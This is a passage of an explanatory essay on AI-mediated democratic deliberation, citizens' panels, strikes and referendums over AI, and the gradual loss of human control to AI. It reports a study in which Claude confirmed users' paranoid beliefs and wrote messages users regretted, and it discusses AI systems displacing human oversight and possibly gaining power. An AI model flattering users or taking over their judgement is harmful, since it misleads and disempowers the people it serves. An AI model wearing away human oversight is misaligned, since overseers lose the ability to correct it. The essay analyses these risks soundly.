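The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scored 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, but it didn't rise when people only read and rated each other's opinions. Views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the method may matter more than the AI.

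The system's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers repeated the exercise with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, over three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert witnesses, and the system can't check facts. If everyone in a group is wrong about how many prisoners reoffend, they could agree on a well-written statement that repeats the error.

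AI mediation is harder to use with large groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is difficult to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes some that the AI made up. The paper suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables ten at a time, and then combining those results. People could check the statement at every stage. But a view held by one person at each table could disappear in the first round, even though 100 people hold it.

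People's time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI makes the mediator faster, but participants still have to read, write and come back. The paper explores having AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save time, but people who send a representative don't hear anyone else's reasons, so they lose the education Dewey expected from democracy.

Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that designing a discussion to produce consensus may conflict with letting people reason freely together. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it is fair.

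A more practical problem arises when the subject is AI itself. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, so people would have good reason to want a different mediator to summarise the public's views on how to regulate Google.

### Who sets the question, and who has to listen?

A small panel can easily miss the people who know most about a harm. If 5% of the population has had trouble with an automated decision, there is a 54% chance that 12 randomly chosen people will include none of them (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). With 150 people, the chance is less than 0.1%. Organisers usually balance panels by age, sex and region, but that doesn't make it more likely that they include such people. Volunteers may also differ from people who ignore the invitation, however large the panel is.

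The sponsor also decides what people discuss. Anthropic's participants could say how a chatbot should behave, but not whether the company should build a more powerful one or what it should charge. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out decisions about how an AI company is run and could distract from those decisions.

No sponsor in these examples had to do what people recommended:

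| Process | Participants | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, 2023 | About a dozen people in England | A mention at a climate event within two weeks |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | One principle added to Claude's constitution |
| Taiwan's online assembly, 2024 | About 450 people | An anti-fraud law, possibly influenced by the assembly |
| European Citizens' Panel, 2026 | About 150 people from 27 countries | A promise to "inform" the Commission's work |

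A good argument against making such recommendations binding is that nobody elected the 150 Europeans or can vote them out if their ideas go wrong. A government could instead promise to answer each recommendation in public and explain any it rejects. Amsterdam's Participation Council called for an end to the city's welfare algorithm and was overruled, but the city at least had to defend its decision.

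The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent assembly in Scotland. It cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. A permanent assembly could check what happened to its earlier recommendations, which is difficult for a panel that disbands after a week.

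### The case against "democratizing AI"

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the idea that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues that many of these decisions don't need the public's approval to be legitimate, and that elected governments and their agencies already exist to make the ones that do. He adds that taking part uses up time and money, which can itself create injustice, and that the public has moral blind spots too. In his view, wider participation is also the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. He would rather make existing public agencies more democratic.

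The point about time is strong, because a single mother with two jobs is less likely than a retired lawyer to spend three weekends on a panel, even if the organisers pay her. But the point applies less to a single panel of 150 people than to asking the whole public about every question.

The objection that existing institutions can do the job holds only if they do it well. New York had an elected council, a hiring law and a department to enforce it, but the department missed most of the problems in the audits it reviewed. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that Americans want action on AI but have little trust in the institutions that would take it, and that consulting the public could help rebuild that trust. Consultation might reduce trust further if the government ignored the answers.

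Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight common sceptical arguments are plausible at first but mistaken. They also note that people disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. Himmelreich's own proposal is a kind of democratization, since he wants agencies to be more accountable to the public. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether citizens should make decisions themselves or have more control over the officials who do.

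### Strikes and referendums

People can also bind companies and governments without being invited to take part. In 2023, about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. The contract they won barred studios from making writers use AI and from treating its output as a writer's source material. It also required studios to tell writers if material they were given came from AI. The writers didn't win a ban on using their scripts to train AI.

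This is close to what Lippmann wanted, a settlement between the people directly involved. The writers knew how studios might use a chatbot to cut their pay, and they could stop work until the studios agreed not to. Job applicants rejected by software have no contract to negotiate and no work to withhold, and they usually don't know each other.

Referendums can be binding too. In 2020, voters in Portland, Maine, strengthened a ban on the use of facial recognition by the city's police and other officials, and gave people the right to sue over violations. Voters could decide whether they wanted the police to use the software on them without knowing how it compares two faces.

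The same day, Californians voted on a law to replace cash bail with risk assessments, which often use algorithms to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. About 56% voted against, so cash bail stayed. The bail industry paid for much of the opposition campaign, but some civil rights groups also opposed the law because they thought the algorithms would discriminate. The ballot gave voters no way to reject both cash bail and risk scores. A citizens' assembly could have proposed a third option but couldn't have made it law.

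### How much did people need to know?

None of these experiments directly tested how much people need to know to decide well. They mostly measured whether people agreed or liked the result, and people can agree on a bad rule. Anthropic's project also can't show how well the least informed people would have decided, because it excluded them.

The study does suggest that people can say what they want from AI without knowing how it works. Participants asked for the AI to keep up with current events, and the researchers removed the request because no constitution could make it do that. But the request was sensible, and chatbots that search the web now largely meet it.

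People need more information when a choice involves a trade-off. Almost everyone wants a fair welfare algorithm, but Amsterdam had to choose between conflicting measures of fairness. To make that choice, a citizen would need someone else to work out how many people in each group would face a needless investigation under each option, but she wouldn't need to know how the model calculated a score.

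American transplant patients have helped decide how an algorithm should allocate donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, people complained that the existing system might be unfair to some groups, including older patients. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and campaigners debated the rules and arrived at a new algorithm that weighed ten factors and was widely praised. Analysts calculated who would get kidneys under different rules, and patients could then argue about whether a younger person's extra years of life should count for more than an older person's time on the waiting list. The process took more than a decade, but the organisation that consulted the patients also set the rules, so it could put the result into practice.

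## Could people lose control without anyone taking it from them?

Regulators, unions and citizens' panels try to win control over AI from the companies and agencies that hold it. People can also give up control gradually, by relying on AI because it is convenient. Someone who asks a chatbot how to answer her boyfriend's text can ignore its advice, but after asking about a hundred texts, she may no longer think to. Some researchers believe whole societies could lose control in much the same way.

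### When does help become a loss of control?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly convince her that the land is only scrub. It might pressure her into the view that jobs matter more than wildlife, although she doesn't really think so. Or she might be too busy to write to the planners and let the chatbot do it, and the letter might misstate her position. This last case fits the definition even though she could have written the letter herself, because the definition is about what happens to people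 rather than what they are capable of.

A person's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for harm. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes what she believes about her illness. The doctor therefore has the potential to disempower her, even though a good doctor doesn't do so.

The conversations took place over eight days in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a more capable model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a loose test, because a rater who called everything "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases.

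Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. The risk also varied by topic. At least moderate potential for one of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

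In the worst cases, Claude usually agreed with what users already believed rather than inventing falsehoods. Some users thought that relatives or spies were following them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Others had it write their romantic messages and specify how many hours to wait before sending them.

The researchers found signs of actual harm less often. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of these users regretted sending a message Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it. The rates may also be higher or lower for other chatbots.

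### Why users like these conversations

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with at least moderate potential for harm. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. But ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, since the signs of this often included regret.

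These ratings suggest that developers who train chatbots on what people like in the moment may teach the chatbots to flatter users. But the ratings don't show that users would have disliked a more cautious answer, because nobody offered them one.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether selecting the answers people are predicted to prefer makes Claude more or less likely to take over a user's judgement. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such behaviour, then picked the answers scored highest by a model that Anthropic had trained to predict people's preferences. On these prompts, the selection didn't change much how often Claude's answers took over the user's judgement.

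### Is losing a skill the same as losing control?

People have always lost skills to technology. Sharma and colleagues count such a loss as disempowerment only if the person needs the skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters to her or act on her values. Someone who can no longer tell whether a friend is angry without asking a chatbot has lost such a skill. A sailor with GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars, but she isn't disempowered, because she still knows where she is and can go where she wants.

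Losing a skill because a tool does the work seems harmless as long as the tool keeps working. But a sailor who can no longer navigate without GPS is in trouble if it fails, and a company can charge more for a tool that its customers can't do without. A harmless loss of skill can therefore become a loss of control later.

To find out whether using AI makes people lose skills, researchers have to take it away and test them. Bastani and colleagues did this with students who had practised with GPT-4. Those students had failed to learn a skill, which is different from losing one they already had.

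Experienced doctors at four Polish clinics may have become worse at finding precancerous growths on their own after the clinics introduced AI that spots growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% before it was introduced and about 22% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too.

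People give mixed reports of how AI affects their thinking. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) describes an Elon University poll of 1,505 American adults in May 2026, including 1,163 chatbot users. Of the users, 39% said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves. But 42% said AI had improved their critical thinking, and only 8% said it had made it worse. So at least 31% of users felt too dependent but did not say AI had made their critical thinking worse. They may be right, since someone can rely on a chatbot for recipes and still think carefully about her job. They may also misjudge their own thinking, as Eleftheriou and colleagues' participants misjudged their own learning.

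### Feeling more capable

Many regular users say that AI gives them more control over their lives. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of whom used chatbots daily. The researchers, some of whom work for Google, asked participants to keep video diaries and interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours.

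A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. Its replies repeatedly indicated that the work was almost done, but it failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it anyway because she felt it had helped her with much bigger things, including recognising spiritual abuse and escaping a religious cult. Many participants similarly put up with errors because they felt more capable overall.

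People with unstable lives reported the largest gains. One woman, who had lost a parent and become estranged from friends and family, called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister". She credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. In the Claude study, conversations with vulnerable users more often had the potential for harm. The people who feel they gain most from chatbots may therefore also be the most at risk.

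The two studies could even describe the same event differently. If a woman leaves her partner after a chatbot calls him toxic, she may think she has taken control of her life, while a researcher reading the transcript may think the chatbot made the decision for her. Who is right depends on what she really valued and whether the chatbot described him fairly, and neither study could check those things.

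Beacock and colleagues chose heavy users, who are more likely to be satisfied, and relied on what those users said about themselves. They warn that some of the gains may be illusory. Participants also rarely felt that AI gave them power over institutions. A German actor and writer described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society.

### How institutions could stop needing people

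Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that such powerlessness could become general and permanent. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the Claude study. By gradual disempowerment they mean a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over what people do in them. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
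2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because these systems depend on their work and thinking.
3. If AI replaces that work and thinking, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Problems in one system can spread to others. For example, a company can spend its profits on lobbying for weaker laws.
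6. If all these systems drift away from what people want, people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and might not even survive.

People could lose control even if every AI faithfully followed the instructions of whoever ran it, as 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, explained when it interviewed Duvenaud in January 2026.

The second claim is the most important. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and she has money because she is paid to work too. If AI did most of the work, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want. This argument resembles Drago and Laine's intelligence curse, but Kulveit and colleagues also consider culture and think power could pass to AI systems themselves, not only to their owners.

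States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that check.

Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an idea that destroyed everyone who believed it would eventually have no one left to spread it. If AI systems write, recommend and summarise much of what people read, harmful ideas could spread with less human help. An early, mostly harmless example is "Sydney", an erratic personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text could later make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

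The evidence for the argument about states comes mainly from countries that depend on oil revenue. *Position* (2026) proposes that governments pass a tax on AI before they stop needing their citizens. But it overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Some governments, such as Oman's, look after people whose taxes they don't need.

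### How one lender gives up human oversight

A company can give up control without anyone there wanting to. Suppose a lender takes in £30 per application and pays £20 for a careful human review, leaving a profit of £10. A rival then lets AI decide alone, saves the £20 and passes £15 of it on to customers:

| Per application | Income | Cost of review | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lenders review | £30 | £20 | £10 |
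| The rival stops reviewing and cuts its prices | £15 | £0 | £15 |
| The first lender matches the prices but keeps reviewing | £15 | £20 | −£5 |
| The first lender stops reviewing too | £15 | £0 | £15 |

The first lender's manager may believe in human review, but she can't lose £5 on every application for long. She might start by having staff review only refusals, then one refusal in 50. Eventually a second AI checks the first, and she reads a monthly summary. Customers benefit by paying less. But experienced reviewers leave, and nobody trains new ones for a job that is disappearing. After ten years the lender might not be able to bring human review back even if it wanted to.

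This outcome isn't inevitable, because the lender would keep human review if it saved more than £20 per application. An airline that stopped checking its aircraft would soon lose passengers, but a lender rarely finds out when it has refused a good borrower. Human oversight is therefore most likely to disappear where the company doesn't notice the people harmed by its absence.

A law that required careful review from every lender would remove the rival's advantage. Kulveit and colleagues support rules like this but expect them to work only for a while, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. Countries without the rule might also grow faster.

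Delegating decisions isn't enough to disempower people permanently. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They consider the loss permanent only when there is no realistic way to restore people's influence. The lender can still restore it in the first year by rehiring its reviewers, but may not be able to in the tenth.

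### Richer but less influential

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay well off or even get richer while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people direct £100 billion of spending today and AI systems direct none. If people later direct £200 billion and AI systems £1,800 billion, people can buy twice as much but control only a tenth of the economy.

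Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Their cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, with artists using new tools and reaching wider audiences, but these peoples have little influence over the states they live in.

Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet even basic needs. AI companies might outbid them for land and electricity, making food and housing unaffordable even if entertainment cost almost nothing. People could go hungry even if the economy were enormous by the usual measures.

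Under relative disempowerment, almost everyone could benefit from AI while almost nobody controlled it. Some people might accept that, but they would have little power to stop a relative loss from becoming an absolute one.

### Would people notice and vote to stop it?

Voters can still pass laws against changes they dislike, so gradual disempowerment can happen only if they don't notice it, don't act or don't succeed. A growing economy could make the change hard to see. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, adds that governments may concentrate on visible emergencies and neglect slow losses. If people's influence fell by 3% a year, no single year's loss would be a crisis, but after 30 years about 40% of their influence would remain (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40).

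*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural change is especially hard to notice because it alters the values by which people would judge it. Someone who gradually comes to prefer AI companions to friends doesn't feel a loss, because she is getting what she now wants. Such unnoticed change is possible but very hard to test for, because people who object have evidently noticed, and a lack of objection could mean either that AI has changed people's values or that they are happy with the result. Books, churches and television have also changed what people want, and not all of those changes were losses.

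Many people already expect AI to do harm. In the Elon University poll, 69% of American adults said AI would weaken bonds between people, and 64% thought it would undermine people's sense of purpose rather than strengthen it. Yet the share using chatbots each week rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65%. Most of Beacock and colleagues' participants also worried about AI's effect on society but didn't plan to change how they used it. Their worry and their plans may be consistent, because one person who stops using a chatbot loses its help without changing AI's effect on society.

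Voting could solve that problem by binding everyone at once, but votes may come to matter less. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which politicians still pass the laws but rely on AI to draft them, explain them and carry them out. They suggest measuring human influence before that happens, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how complicated laws have become. These figures would give voters something specific to object to.

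### Would ownership and the law protect people?

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2025) argues that humans should not rely on owning the companies, land and machines to stay in charge. Some people expect this to work, with humans becoming a class of owners who live off AI's work. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise the essay, England's landed aristocrats started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

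The comparison is only partly worrying. Many aristocratic families lost their influence but stayed rich for generations, some from coal under their land or houses built on it. Their disempowerment was relative, not absolute. The people who overtook them still needed human workers and lived under the same laws.

Owners depend on those laws, because a share certificate is worth something only if courts recognise it and officials enforce their rulings. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 interview *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, Duvenaud discusses how property rights could erode. Governments have often seized property from people who couldn't defend it, and a state that didn't need its citizens' work or consent would have less reason to respect what they owned. But the law won't necessarily collapse, since companies and AI systems that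 trade with each other would also have reason to keep property rights reliable, though perhaps not for everyone.

Taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would help people pay their bills, but it could also shift power to the state, which could threaten to stop paying people who depended on that income. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show how much harm even a democratic state can do to people who rely on its payments.

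### What about resistance?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that scenarios like this leave out much of how societies change, because they describe how each loss of control leads to another but neglect the reactions that could slow or reverse the process. People appear in these scenarios mostly as onlookers, although they have often organised against technologies that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s.

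Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could send societies in different directions:

- People respond to what they believe about AI, not only to what it does. A rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank, and a widespread fear of AI could similarly bring about strict laws before the feared systems exist.
- People who lose work or freedom to AI may organise against it, while those whose jobs depend on AI companies defend it.
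- Countries have different institutions. The European Union's worker protections might soften a shock that would cause much more hardship in the United States.
- Some people may grow attached to AI companions, while others rebel against systems that seem to tell them how to live.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI. The upheaval could halt AI's development, but it could also fail and leave those in power stronger. He therefore considers gradual disempowerment one of several possible futures, and he thinks the change is unlikely to be smooth.

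The criticism is persuasive about the next few years, when companies and governments will still need people, but less so about later stages, because much of the resistance that worked relied on that need. Hollywood's writers won limits on AI because studios couldn't make new shows without them, while the Luddites, who were easier to replace, lost. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this kind of bargaining power. If they are right, resistance is most likely to succeed early, before most people have felt much harm.

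### Would the few in control keep the benefits?

If gradual disempowerment happened, even the people who seemed to control AI might not gain for long. The lender's manager faces the same pressure her reviewers faced. If an AI makes better decisions than she does, the owners can replace her or let the AI overrule her. The owners may then receive larger dividends from a company they no longer understand, and investors who insist on making their own decisions may lose money to those who don't. Presidents and generals could face similar pressure from rival countries.

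An owner could ask an obedient AI to warn her when she was losing control, but she might be unable to act on the warning even if it was accurate. Like the lender that kept its reviewers, she would fall behind if she slowed down alone.

A company with a monopoly can slow down and pay for human oversight without losing customers, and a government that dominates the world needn't worry about falling behind. But a monopoly has less reason to share AI's gains through lower prices, and customers or voters would find it harder to challenge a company or government without rivals. Competition therefore helps spread AI's benefits but makes it harder for anyone, including the winners, to stay in control.
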